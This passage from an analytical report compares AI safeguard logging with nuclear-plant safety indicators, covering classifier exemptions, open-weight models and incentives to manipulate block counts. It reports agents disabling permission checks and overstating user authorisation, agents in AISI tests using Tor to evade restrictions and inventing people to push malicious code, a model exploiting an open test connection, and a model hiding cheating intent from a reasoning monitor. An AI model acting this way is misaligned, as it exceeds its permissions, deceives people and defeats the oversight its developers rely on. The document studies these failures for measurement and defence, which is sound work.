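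The share of exempt traffic also depends on how the developer grants exemptions. The approval in Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an e-mail to one customer, covers a single organisation's account. Larger customers can limit the exemption to a particular group, but on Anthropic's Team plans it covers every user. A rise in exempt traffic might therefore mean only that an approved company hired more people who do no security work, so it is worth tracking the exempt share of high-risk requests as well.

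### Agents without permission checks

Users can also switch off the checks on an agent, as in Codex's full-access mode, which skips the reviewer agent. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer denied seven of 10,000 actions. If users moved half of that work to full access, the reviewer would probably deny only three or four, even though the agent behaved no better.

OpenAI is urging Daybreak customers to leave full-access mode and use the reviewer. An approved customer who stays in full-access mode has two outer layers off at once, so a register should record which safeguards are off together as well as how many hours each is off.

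An agent can disable a check itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports very rare cases in internal use where the model started helper agents with their permission checks turned off. In other rare cases, it worked around classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored, and Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task. Still, 0.01% of ten million completions is 1,000. These cases belong in the same category as CCPS's devices defeated outside the procedure, and each deserves an investigation, however briefly the check was off.

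### The tests of July 2026

Evaluators often switch classifiers off on purpose, as OpenAI did in its ExploitGym tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also did so when it compared two simulated computer networks. It ran seven models a total of 122 times and gave the agents open internet access, partly so they could download tools.

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of the 122 runs then took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

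A count of blocked requests or refused connections would have missed all of this, because the agents had permission to use the internet and no cyber classifier was running. AISI found out when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around network restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert, but by then the behaviour had lasted about three days.

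The 122 runs are the exposure, and a record of them would have been a reason to watch more closely. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs and Sol in one of 35, but these failure rates are rough because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty task description also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules.

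Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet and the missing classifiers. AISI accepts that its choices helped make the outcome possible. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved, which in a plant would be an overdue bypass. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports ambiguity about how each side expected the internet-enabled tests to run.

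AISI is now adding controls that would be expected in a process plant. Evaluators will have to justify internet access each time, and new monitoring will be able to block actions during a test.

The three incidents Anthropic reported on 30 July were different, because internet access was supposed to be off. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* explains that a mistake in an outside company's test environment left a connection open, and Claude found and used it. Anthropic had relied on that environment as its only containment. A register of approved exemptions would have listed AISI's open internet access but not this accidental connection. The remedy is closer to a proof test, and Anthropic's new controls include checking that a test environment is isolated.

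### Measures for exemptions

Developers could report five figures alongside their block counts:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt share | Exempt requests ÷ all requests, and the same for high-risk requests | 2% and 40% in the invented service |
| Time switched off | Hours or runs with each safeguard off, alone or together | AISI's 122 runs |
| Overdue exemptions | Exemptions past their review date ÷ all exemptions | AISI's outdated judgement on internet access |
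| Unapproved bypasses | Cases in which a fault, a user or an agent disabled a safeguard | The open connection in Anthropic's tests |
| Harm under exemption | Confirmed harmful requests ÷ exempt high-risk requests reviewed | Four in 400 |

A developer can calculate what share of high-risk requests comes from exempt accounts by keeping the classifier running on those accounts without letting it block anything. This also produces a list of requests the classifier would have blocked, and reviewers can check whether each one fits the customer's approved work. A plant can similarly count demands during a bypass if a second gauge keeps recording the pressure.

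This requires the developer to keep the data. Anthropic makes data retention a condition of its cyber programme so that it can watch for misuse, but customers who are already exempt from retention for its most capable models can keep their exemption in the programme. For those customers, Anthropic could store running totals from the classifier, but its staff could not go back and check the requests.

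Overdue exemptions are easy to count if each exemption has a review date. Anthropic says it can review, narrow or withdraw access at any time, but its published rules give no expiry date for approvals. Approvals also carry over to stronger models. In October, Anthropic moved members of its earlier programmes into the new tiers without a new application, and it included future models in every tier. On one of its cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, so a customer approved for the first soon had access to a model considerably better at hacking. It would be sensible to review approvals whenever a new model is released, at least for the tiers that allow users to write exploits.

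## Which demands on AI safeguards go unlogged?

A developer can still count exempt customers' requests, but some demands leave no record with anyone who could count them. Someone may ask a model on their own laptop to write a computer virus, or a shop's website may turn away an AI agent without telling the agent's developer. TCAS gives no advisories near the ground, which creates a milder version of the problem in aviation. Radar still tracks aircraft there, so analysts can find close encounters later, but nothing comparable tracks what people type into a private machine.

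### Who could hold the record?

| Unlogged demand | Who could hold a record | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request to a downloaded model | Whoever runs the model, or a company that hosts it | Technology; for hosts, commercial interest |
| Request under an agreement not to retain data | The developer or the customer | Contract and privacy |
| Request to a model on a phone or laptop | The maker of the device or app | Privacy, and often the lack of a connection |
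| Refusal that no program labels | The developer | The cost of labelling |
| Harmful request that every layer misses | The developer, which has the text but not the verdict | Technology |
| Agent action that an outside system blocks | The owner of that system | Commercial interest, contract and privacy |

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans all depend on controlling access to the model, which the developer can no longer do after releasing it. Users can often remove the trained refusals too. A request to a model with no safeguards isn't strictly a demand, because there is no safety system to call on. But the same request would have been a demand on a monitored service, so it still matters when estimating how much harm people attempt.

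A developer that has agreed not to retain a customer's data can keep at most a running total of blocks. That total is nearly useless if fewer than 2% of blocks stop a harmful request, as in the earlier example. The customer could keep the text and check a sample itself, but it has little reason to report its employees' misuse to the developer.

Unlabelled refusals are the easiest gap to fix. If the true refusal rate is 1%, labelling 10,000 random conversations estimates it to within about 0.2 percentage points.

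Records of blocks by outside systems are harder to collect. When an agent in AISI's July tests tried to add malicious code to a public software project, the project's maintainer rejected it. A website's owner may not know that a visitor was an AI agent, or which company's model it used. Companies may also be reluctant to publicise attacks, and their logs contain other customers' data. Developers could have their agents identify themselves and give website owners an address for reports, though an agent trying to break in might hide its identity.

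### How far behind are open-weight models?

People who want dangerous help may lose little capability by leaving a monitored service for an open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. On its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, the average gap was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

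Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists this estimate along with an earlier one and a newer one for cyber skills:

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
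| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

AISI tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, and it matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. It also thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open-weight models.

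The lag could grow again. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block exploit development, so even a complete log of its refusals would have contained little about these tasks.

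A model that is half a year behind can still do serious damage. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. If a criminal did this on a private machine, no AI developer would have a blocked request to count.

### How much use do developers' logs miss?

The best current figures on use come from gateways, which pass customers' requests on to many companies' models and measure use in tokens, or short pieces of text. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found that open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens on the gateway OpenRouter by late 2025. Mozilla put their share of real-world use at roughly a third in July 2026.

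The share has risen much faster on another gateway, run by the software company Vercel. The April to July figures come from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) and its next edition, the August figures from TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, and the September figures from Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*.

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
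|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | Nearly 9% |
| August | 56% | 14% |
| September | Over 71% | About 23% |

A shift like this could badly distort a closed developer's log. Suppose the closed models' share of all requests fell from 89% to 29%, as their share of tokens did here, and harmful requests moved in the same proportion. Closed developers would block about two-thirds fewer requests, even though people were asking for the same things.

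But one gateway is a poor guide to the whole market. Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel* points out that the service exists to make switching easy, so its customers' switching is unsurprising. Token shares also provide little evidence of danger. Aubakirova and colleagues found that more than half of open-weight use on OpenRouter was roleplay and storytelling.

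These figures also leave out the use of models on people's own computers, which is the hardest to log because it doesn't need a gateway. Its share of total use is unknown but could grow, because Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less.

Much of the remaining open-weight use runs on the computers of hosting companies, which could keep a record of demands. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* predicts that businesses will adopt open-weight models faster than they learn to run them. It reports that one host, Fireworks, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day, or about 1,200 trillion a month. That is roughly 12 times the 100 trillion that Clubic gives for Vercel's gateway. A few hosts could therefore count demands for a large part of open-weight use. They would have to pay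 for classifiers, though, and Fireworks says that over 95% of its traffic goes to models specialised on customers' proprietary data. Those customers might object to anyone checking their requests.

### Estimating what two detectors both missed

A partial log still gives a minimum number of demands, and it shows the trend if it covers a constant share of them. Comparing two partial logs of the same traffic can also give an estimate of how many demands both missed, as with the two records of valve lifts in the earlier example.

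Suppose a developer runs two detectors on all its traffic. Detector A reads each request separately and detector B follows whole sessions. After reviewers remove the false alarms, A has found 800 harmful requests and B has found 500, including 400 that A also found. A therefore caught 80% of B's cases. If A catches 80% of all harmful requests, there must be about 1,000. Together the detectors found 900, so both missed about 100:

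missed by both ≈ found only by A × found only by B ÷ found by both = 400 × 100 ÷ 400 = 100.

Chance alone makes this uncertain by about 30 either way. A much larger error can arise if the detectors do not miss requests independently, as these invented cases show:

| Situation | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Estimated missed | Actually missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent detectors | 800 | 500 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
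| Another 800 requests that neither can recognise | 800 | 500 | 400 | 100 | 900 |
| Skilful requests are hard for both | 550 | 550 | 425 | 37 | 325 |
| Each is good at a different kind of request | 550 | 550 | 180 | 761 | 80 |

In the second row, the extra 800 requests might be parts of an attack that someone split up, as GTG-1002 did. The developer's figures are the same in both rows, so no calculation on them can reveal the problem.

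The third row assumes 500 crude requests, of which each detector catches 90%, and 500 skilful ones, of which each catches 20%. The estimate is far too low because the two detectors mostly catch the same crude requests. If analysts can tell the two groups apart and estimate each separately, they get the correct total of 1,000. In the fourth row, the estimate is much too high because the detectors rarely catch the same requests. For example, one might be good at catching chemistry requests and the other at catching hacking requests.

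Two classifiers trained on the same examples will probably share blind spots, so it is better to pair detectors that use different evidence, such as the text of requests and the pattern of payments. Cases reported by outsiders offer a rough check. If the detectors catch 900 of every 1,000 harmful requests, they should already have flagged about 18 of 20 reported cases. If they flagged only ten, they probably share a blind spot.

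Both detectors also have to check every request. If an input classifier blocks a request before the model answers, an output classifier has nothing to examine, so the overlap between the two detectors will be too small. The developer can avoid this by replaying a sample of the blocked requests in a test system.

### Counting without reading conversations

Some privacy obstacles disappear if analysts need only totals. Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in 2024, uses a model to summarise each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a description of each group. Analysts see only the groups that include enough different users.

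Clio can serve as a second detector. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts producing search engine spam, although each conversation looked harmless on its own. Anthropic also compared Clio's results with its classifiers' flags to find harmful conversations the classifiers had missed and harmless ones they had flagged.

Clio's minimum group size protects privacy but hides rare dangerous requests. If a group needed 50 users to be reported, ten people asking about nerve agents would not appear. Clio also needs the text of conversations, so it can't recover requests the developer has already deleted.

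Urania, a 2025 design by researchers mostly at Google, offers stronger privacy guarantees. It uses differential privacy, which adds random noise so that any one person's data can barely affect the published results. If each person can add at most one to a count, noise of one or two is often sufficient, which would hardly change a monthly total of 2,000 demands.

Phones must add more noise to their reports if their owners don't trust anyone to collect the true answers. Suppose each phone tosses a virtual coin. On heads it reports truthfully whether its model blocked a request that month, and on tails it reports "yes" or "no" at random. A "yes" doesn't prove that any one owner had a request blocked, but analysts can estimate the total by correcting for the expected random answers. With a million phones, of which 10,000 had a block, the estimate would usually be within about 1,700 of the truth.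 If only 100 phones had a block, the error would be about as large but the true count would be far smaller, so the estimate would be useless. This method suits common events better than the rare requests that worry developers most. Anyone planning serious harm could also use an app that reports nothing.

A gateway can already classify a sample of its traffic, as the OpenRouter study shows. OpenRouter ran a topic classifier on about 0.25% of prompts and responses, and gave Aubakirova and colleagues only the resulting categories. The categories were subjects such as programming or roleplay, so a request for an exploit could count as programming. To count demands on safeguards, OpenRouter would need a classifier for harm. If one request in 100,000 were harmful, a 0.25% sample of a billion requests would contain about 25 harmful ones. With that many, OpenRouter could detect a doubling but not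 a rise of a fifth.

### Do stricter safeguards move demands elsewhere?

There is good evidence that some users move to other models when safeguards hinder them. Zhipu's staff switched to models with weaker safeguards when Claude Fable's safeguards hindered their work, and the life-sciences platform with the chikungunya request had built an automatic fallback to a competitor. But these users moved, or planned to move, to other companies' services, where somebody could still have logged their requests.

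The rise of open-weight models on Vercel's gateway is weak evidence of displacement, because price explains it better. Vercel says the July shift from Google to DeepSeek was concentrated in consumer-facing work such as personal assistants, which safeguards probably rarely block. Honest users also choose open-weight models for sensitive work. For example, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

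Some dangerous users have also chosen closed models. GTG-1002, for example, used Claude for its spying operation, although it could have downloaded an open-weight model. Such groups may find a closed model more convenient, or expect to get around its safeguards. People who want the strongest hacking help also have a reason to use closed models, since open-weight models are several months behind. Developers' logs are therefore likely to be most useful for requests that need the newest capabilities, and to become less useful as open-weight models catch up.

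A better test would compare requests before and after a rule change. Suppose a developer tightens its cyber safeguards but leaves its biology safeguards alone, and harmful cyber requests on its service fall from 1,000 a month to 600. Meanwhile, harmful cyber requests to companies that host open-weight models rise from 200 a month to 400, and biology requests stay level in both places. About half of the 400 missing requests have probably moved to those hosts. The other 200 may have stopped, moved to private machines or changed their wording enough to escape the developer's detectors.

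## Who gains from a lower or higher count?

Even a complete log can mislead if the people it measures have a reason to want a lower or higher count. They may change what they record or act less safely to keep an event off the record. The US nuclear industry has argued since the 1980s over whether counting manual scrams, in which operators shut a reactor down by hand, leads operators to act less safely.

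### The warning about manual scrams

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's own safety organisation, warned the NRC in 1985 that pressure to reduce scrams could make operators hesitate to start one. Its president, Zack Pate, made the case at length in a letter in September 1989. Taylor (1989) passed the letter to the NRC's commissioners in *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators*.

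Pate feared that operators who saw every scram as a black mark would wait to see whether a problem cleared up. Technicians might also adjust equipment less cautiously. Eventually a reactor might fail to scram when it needed to. INPO published figures for automatic scrams but, for this reason, not for manual ones.

His evidence was thin. He found that 37 of 61 recent NRC assessments mentioned unplanned automatic scrams, and he cited several events since early 1988 in which operators had been slow to scram by hand. He conceded that he couldn't attribute the delays directly to NRC pressure, but noted that the NRC had emphasised scram trends at most of the plants involved. That was probably true of most plants anyway, since about 60% of all the assessments he reviewed mentioned scrams.

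Pate also wanted the NRC to adopt the industry's indicators and stop developing new ones for maintenance, so the letter was partly about who should control them. Taylor, the NRC's acting executive director, generally disagreed that his staff were misusing the indicators but promised clearer guidance.

The argument returned in March 2000, when the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC to leave manual scrams out of the count, less than three weeks before the NRC's new oversight programme was due to start. The commissioners responded in their written votes, in NRC's *Results of the Revised Reactor Oversight Process Pilot Program* (2000). Commissioner Merrifield had been asking plant managers and public interest groups about manual scrams for about a year, and none had raised this worry. Chairman Meserve noted that plant owners seemed to disagree about whether it mattered in practice. Commissioner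 Diaz was more sympathetic to the request and wanted the NRC to concentrate on why operators had to shut a reactor down.

Leaving out manual scrams would have excluded 67 of the 178 scrams at power in 1998 and 1999, or 38%, according to Spector (2000) in *Reactor Oversight Process Initial Implementation Public Meeting*. Operators could also have lowered a count of automatic scrams alone by shutting the reactor down by hand just before it tripped. A manual shutdown would be safe, but the record would no longer show that anything had gone wrong.

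The commissioners kept manual scrams in the count for the start of the programme. They told their staff to report back on possible solutions by 31 May, according to Vietti-Cook's *Staff Requirements* (2000). The industry kept lobbying. NRC's *G20000266/LTR-00-0342* (2008), an index of correspondence, lists a joint letter of 19 May from the Nuclear Energy Institute, INPO and the World Association of Nuclear Operators. Pate was one of the letter's three authors, this time for the World Association.

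### The six-month pilot

The industry proposed an indicator that avoided the word "scram". It would count any unplanned shutdown in response to abnormal conditions, by any method, if the reactor was shut down within 15 minutes of the operators starting to stop the reaction. An operator would gain nothing by choosing another equally fast method. An April draft had set the window at 30 minutes, starting when someone identified the problem.

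NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000) sets out the pilot, which began that October at 21 reactors, and the five tests that the new indicator and a companion indicator had to pass. NRC (2002) gives the results:

| What the NRC checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether the new indicator counted the same scrams | The same eight in the pilot, but it would probably have missed 13 of the industry's 92 scrams in 2000 |
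| Whether the companion indicator found shutdowns that lost normal cooling | It found two, and the existing version found none |
| Whether plants could report accurately without much clarification | No |
| Whether the change reduced unintended consequences | No |
| Whether it added to plants' reporting work | Not in itself, but one of the clarifications it needed could |

A simple clarification would have restored six of the 13 missing scrams to the count, but the working group could not find one that would restore the other seven.

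The identical result in the pilot was weak evidence that the two indicators were equivalent. If the new indicator misses 14% of scrams at random, it still has about a 30% chance of catching all eight (0.86⁸). The larger set of records from 2000 was much more informative.

The pilot was an even weaker test of whether operators hesitate. The NRC continued to judge the 21 reactors by the old indicator and set no thresholds for the new one, so operators had the same incentives as before. To measure hesitation, the NRC would have needed to compare operators at plants close to a threshold with those at plants far from one, and see how long each group took to scram the reactor once conditions called for it.

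The NRC kept the old indicator for scrams and adopted a clearer definition of lost cooling. It concluded that the replacements would probably increase any unintended consequences, but did not explain why. One possible reason is the 15-minute limit, since a crew could avoid having a shutdown counted by taking 16 minutes.

Manual scrams still count today, which seems the better choice. The industry offered little evidence that operators hesitated to scram, and its replacement measure would not have removed the incentive to delay. The automatic system also limits the harm from many delays, as it would have at the Columbia reactor in 2026.

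The incentive from the NRC's colours has probably weakened too. The rating of a reactor that runs all year turns white at the fourth scram. At the current average of about half a scram per reactor a year, chance alone would leave only one or two of the 95 reactors with three or more in the past year. For crews at the other reactors, one more scram would not change the colour, although a plant might still count every scram against its own targets.

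### Plants that manage the number

Pate's letter contains better evidence about another count, the maintenance backlog. An NRC regional office had pressed one nuclear station to reduce its backlog, and staff became reluctant to submit repair requests. When INPO's evaluators inspected the station, they found that an exceptionally large share of the defects they saw were missing from the maintenance system. The backlog could therefore shrink while the defects remained. Pate gives no percentage and describes only one station, but the evaluators could compare their own list of defects with the official one.

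He also quotes Jerome Lederer, a former head of the Flight Safety Foundation, on the early US airmail service. Lederer blamed many pilots' deaths on pressure from the post office, which had to prove to Congress that airmail was reliable. This is one expert's recollection, with no comparison group, but it describes the same danger as the argument over manual scrams. A cancelled flight, like a scram, is hard to hide, so the way to improve the reliability figure is to fly when staying on the ground would be safer.

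Money can add to the pressure. By 1989, several state regulators were considering tying, or had begun to tie, a utility's permitted rate of return to particular indicator values. Pate predicted that this would do harm and that a focus on reported equipment failures would penalise the most conscientious reporters, but he measured neither effect. There is firmer evidence that a legal duty can increase reporting, as with the tenfold rise in child trafficking reports to NCMEC.

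The indicator for unplanned power changes raised a similar problem. The NRC worried that the 72-hour limit might lead a plant to run with a fault for three days to avoid the count. The industry replied that it had no firm evidence of this, according to Spector (2000), in *Reactor Oversight Process Summary of Public Meeting Held on June 14, 2000*.

The simplest remedy would have been to count every large power change, which would have left less room for manipulation. But the industry warned that plants might then put off useful maintenance that required them to reduce power. Counting every change would also have made boiling-water reactors look much worse than pressurised-water reactors, partly because of ordinary work. In industry data from about half of its reactors for 1996 to 1998, boiling-water reactors averaged about 28 large changes, compared with 12 at pressurised-water reactors, and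 36% of the changes at boiling-water reactors came from routine adjustments of the control rods.

### Why AI developers might want either number

AI developers can gain from fewer blocks, because false alarms annoy customers, interrupt agents and take up reviewers' time, and because a low count suggests that the model behaves well. Anthropic, for example, presented a 60% drop in interventions by its cyber safeguards as an improvement for users of Fable 5.1.

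A high number can also be good publicity. OpenAI, for example, reported a tenfold rise in blocked activity for GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards. Both companies may be describing real improvements. But since one can advertise fewer blocks and the other more, neither a fall nor a rise is evidence of safety without further information.

Suppose a company's agents try 1,000 dangerous actions in a month, and its classifier blocks 900 of them. It also blocks 2,100 of a million harmless actions. The company could report this month in several ways, or change the classifier:

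| What the company does | Blocks reported | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts every block | 3,000 | 100 | 2,100 |
| Counts only correct blocks | 900 | 100 | 2,100 |
| Merges retries within a session | 380 | 100 | 2,100 |
| Relabels a third of correct blocks as "redirected" | 600 | 100 | 2,100 |
| Loosens the classifier and counts every block | 1,650 | 400 | 1,050 |
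| Tightens the classifier and counts every block | 6,950 | 50 | 6,000 |

The first four rows describe the same month and the same danger. Merging retries is sensible if the company does it every month, but a company that switched methods without saying so could appear to have cut dangerous behaviour by more than half, from 900 to 380. The last two rows show that moving the classifier's threshold can also change the real risk, sometimes in the opposite direction to the count. Loosening it cuts blocks by 45% but quadruples the dangerous actions that get through.

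A company can also inflate the count with worthless events. If it counts attacks by its own testers, for example, it can report an impressive number of blocks without making users any safer.

Teams within a company may also have different incentives. The team responsible for the model's behaviour looks better if the number of blocks falls, while the team that runs the classifier may justify its budget more easily if the number rises. It would be unwise to let either team decide alone which blocks were real.

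### Training a model on its own blocked actions

Developers can use blocked actions to train the next version of a model, for instance by lowering its score whenever the classifier stops it. They hope the model will stop trying dangerous things, but it would also score better if it learned to do them in ways the classifier does not recognise.

In the example above, suppose training cuts the number of correct blocks from 900 to 270. If the model now tries only 300 dangerous actions and the classifier still catches 90%, 30 get through. If the model still tries 1,000, 730 get through. The number of blocks is the same in both cases, so it can't be used alone to distinguish the better model from the much more dangerous one.

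OpenAI researchers reported a related effect in 2025. They used one model to monitor another's written reasoning and penalised the second model when that reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When penalised enough, the second model learned to hide its intention and kept cheating. A classifier that checks actions may be harder to evade, because the model still has to carry out the harmful step. But a model can split the step into smaller ones or disguise it, as an OpenAI model did with a blocked login credential.

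Training on failures can also work, as it did with the tests that OpenAI built from its agents' failures. To tell whether the model has become safer or has only learned to avoid the classifier, the developer needs a measurement that training has not affected. It could keep the findings of a second detector, or of a group of human reviewers, out of training and compare them with the classifier's. If the classifier's blocks fall by 70% but the independent reviewers find as many dangerous actions as before, the model has probably learned to avoid the classifier. The developer would have to give up some useful training data and pay for a detector used only for measurement.

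### Remedies and what they cost

Automatic logging prevents the underreporting that INPO found at the station with the maintenance backlog, because nobody has to decide whether to file a report. It is also cheap for AI developers, whose safeguards already run on computers, though storing the details raises privacy problems. But it doesn't remove the incentive to keep the count low. Scrams are almost impossible to hide, so the nuclear dispute was about whether operators would start one.

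Logs also need consistent definitions. The NRC explains that it dropped a proposed indicator for leaks from reactor containment buildings partly because some plants recorded the leakage before dealing with it and others only afterward. An AI developer could create the same confusion by testing for missed attacks before repairs one year and after repairs the next. Even a justified change in definition can look like a decline in safety, since the nuclear pilot counted two events under its new definition of lost cooling and none under the old one.

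Developers can count under both the old and new definitions for a while, as they can with a new classifier. That takes extra work, and a fixed definition can become outdated as products change. For example, an old rule for counting chatbot requests may make little sense for an agent that works all night.

Outside auditors can check whether a company follows its own definitions. All US reactor owners voluntarily submit their figures, and NRC inspectors have reviewed how plants collect and report the data. NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Performance Metrics*, a self-assessment, found the reports accurate and timely, with few discrepancies. But commenters on the programme disagreed about how well the indicators avoided unintended consequences. An audit can confirm that a plant had two scrams without showing whether an operator waited too long before starting one.

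For AI, auditors would have to examine actions that the classifier allowed as well as those it blocked. Such audits would be one of the more expensive remedies because they would require access to customers' data and experts to judge it.

Another remedy is to publish two or more measures that are hard to improve by the same trick. The NRC does this for emergency drills. One indicator is the share of key decisions, such as notifying the authorities, that staff make correctly and on time over two years. A plant needs at least 90% to stay green. A plant could meet that target by sending the same well-rehearsed team to every drill, so a second indicator requires at least 80% of key emergency staff to have taken part in a drill or a real event during those two years.

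A plant can still raise its success rate, most easily by holding more drills. A plant with 14 failures in 120 decisions scores 88%, and 40 more correct decisions would raise that to 91%. The NRC considered limiting this but allowed it because extra practice makes staff better prepared. Adding harmless requests to an AI service also lowers the share of blocked requests, but without making anyone safer.

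For AI safeguards, the natural set of measures is the number of confirmed demands, the share of harmful cases the safeguard misses (the miss rate), and the share of harmless cases it blocks (the false-positive rate). In the earlier table, loosening the classifier lowers the false-positive rate from 0.21% to about 0.1% but raises the miss rate from 10% to 40%. Tightening it lowers the miss rate to 5% but nearly triples the false-positive rate. Moving the threshold therefore cannot make both rates look better. A developer could still get a low miss rate by choosing easy test cases, so outsiders should choose at least some of the cases.

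The hardest decision is how far to separate data used for learning from data used for penalties. INPO discussed indicators mainly with senior executives, let each company set its own goals and discouraged outsiders from using the numbers for their own purposes. It found that most of the maintenance indicators it had tried were easy to manipulate, especially when people used them to compare plants. Keeping the data private reduces the reason to manipulate it, but it also prevents the public from seeing which plants are doing badly, and the industry has an obvious interest in keeping that hidden.

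A reasonable compromise for AI is to publish audited totals and keep individual reports for learning, with no penalty for an honest report. Regulators could reserve penalties for concealing events or failing to act on them. Diaz took a similar view of reactors in 2000. He wrote that plant owners were responsible for safety actions with or without indicators, and that the NRC would consider a failure to act when it judged a plant.

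This matters most when a person has to decide whether to stop something, as under OpenAI's new rule on pausing after severe alerts. If managers held the number of pauses against a team, the team would have a reason to wait, as INPO feared reactor operators would. Managers should instead review cases where staff didn't pause, including those that ended without harm.
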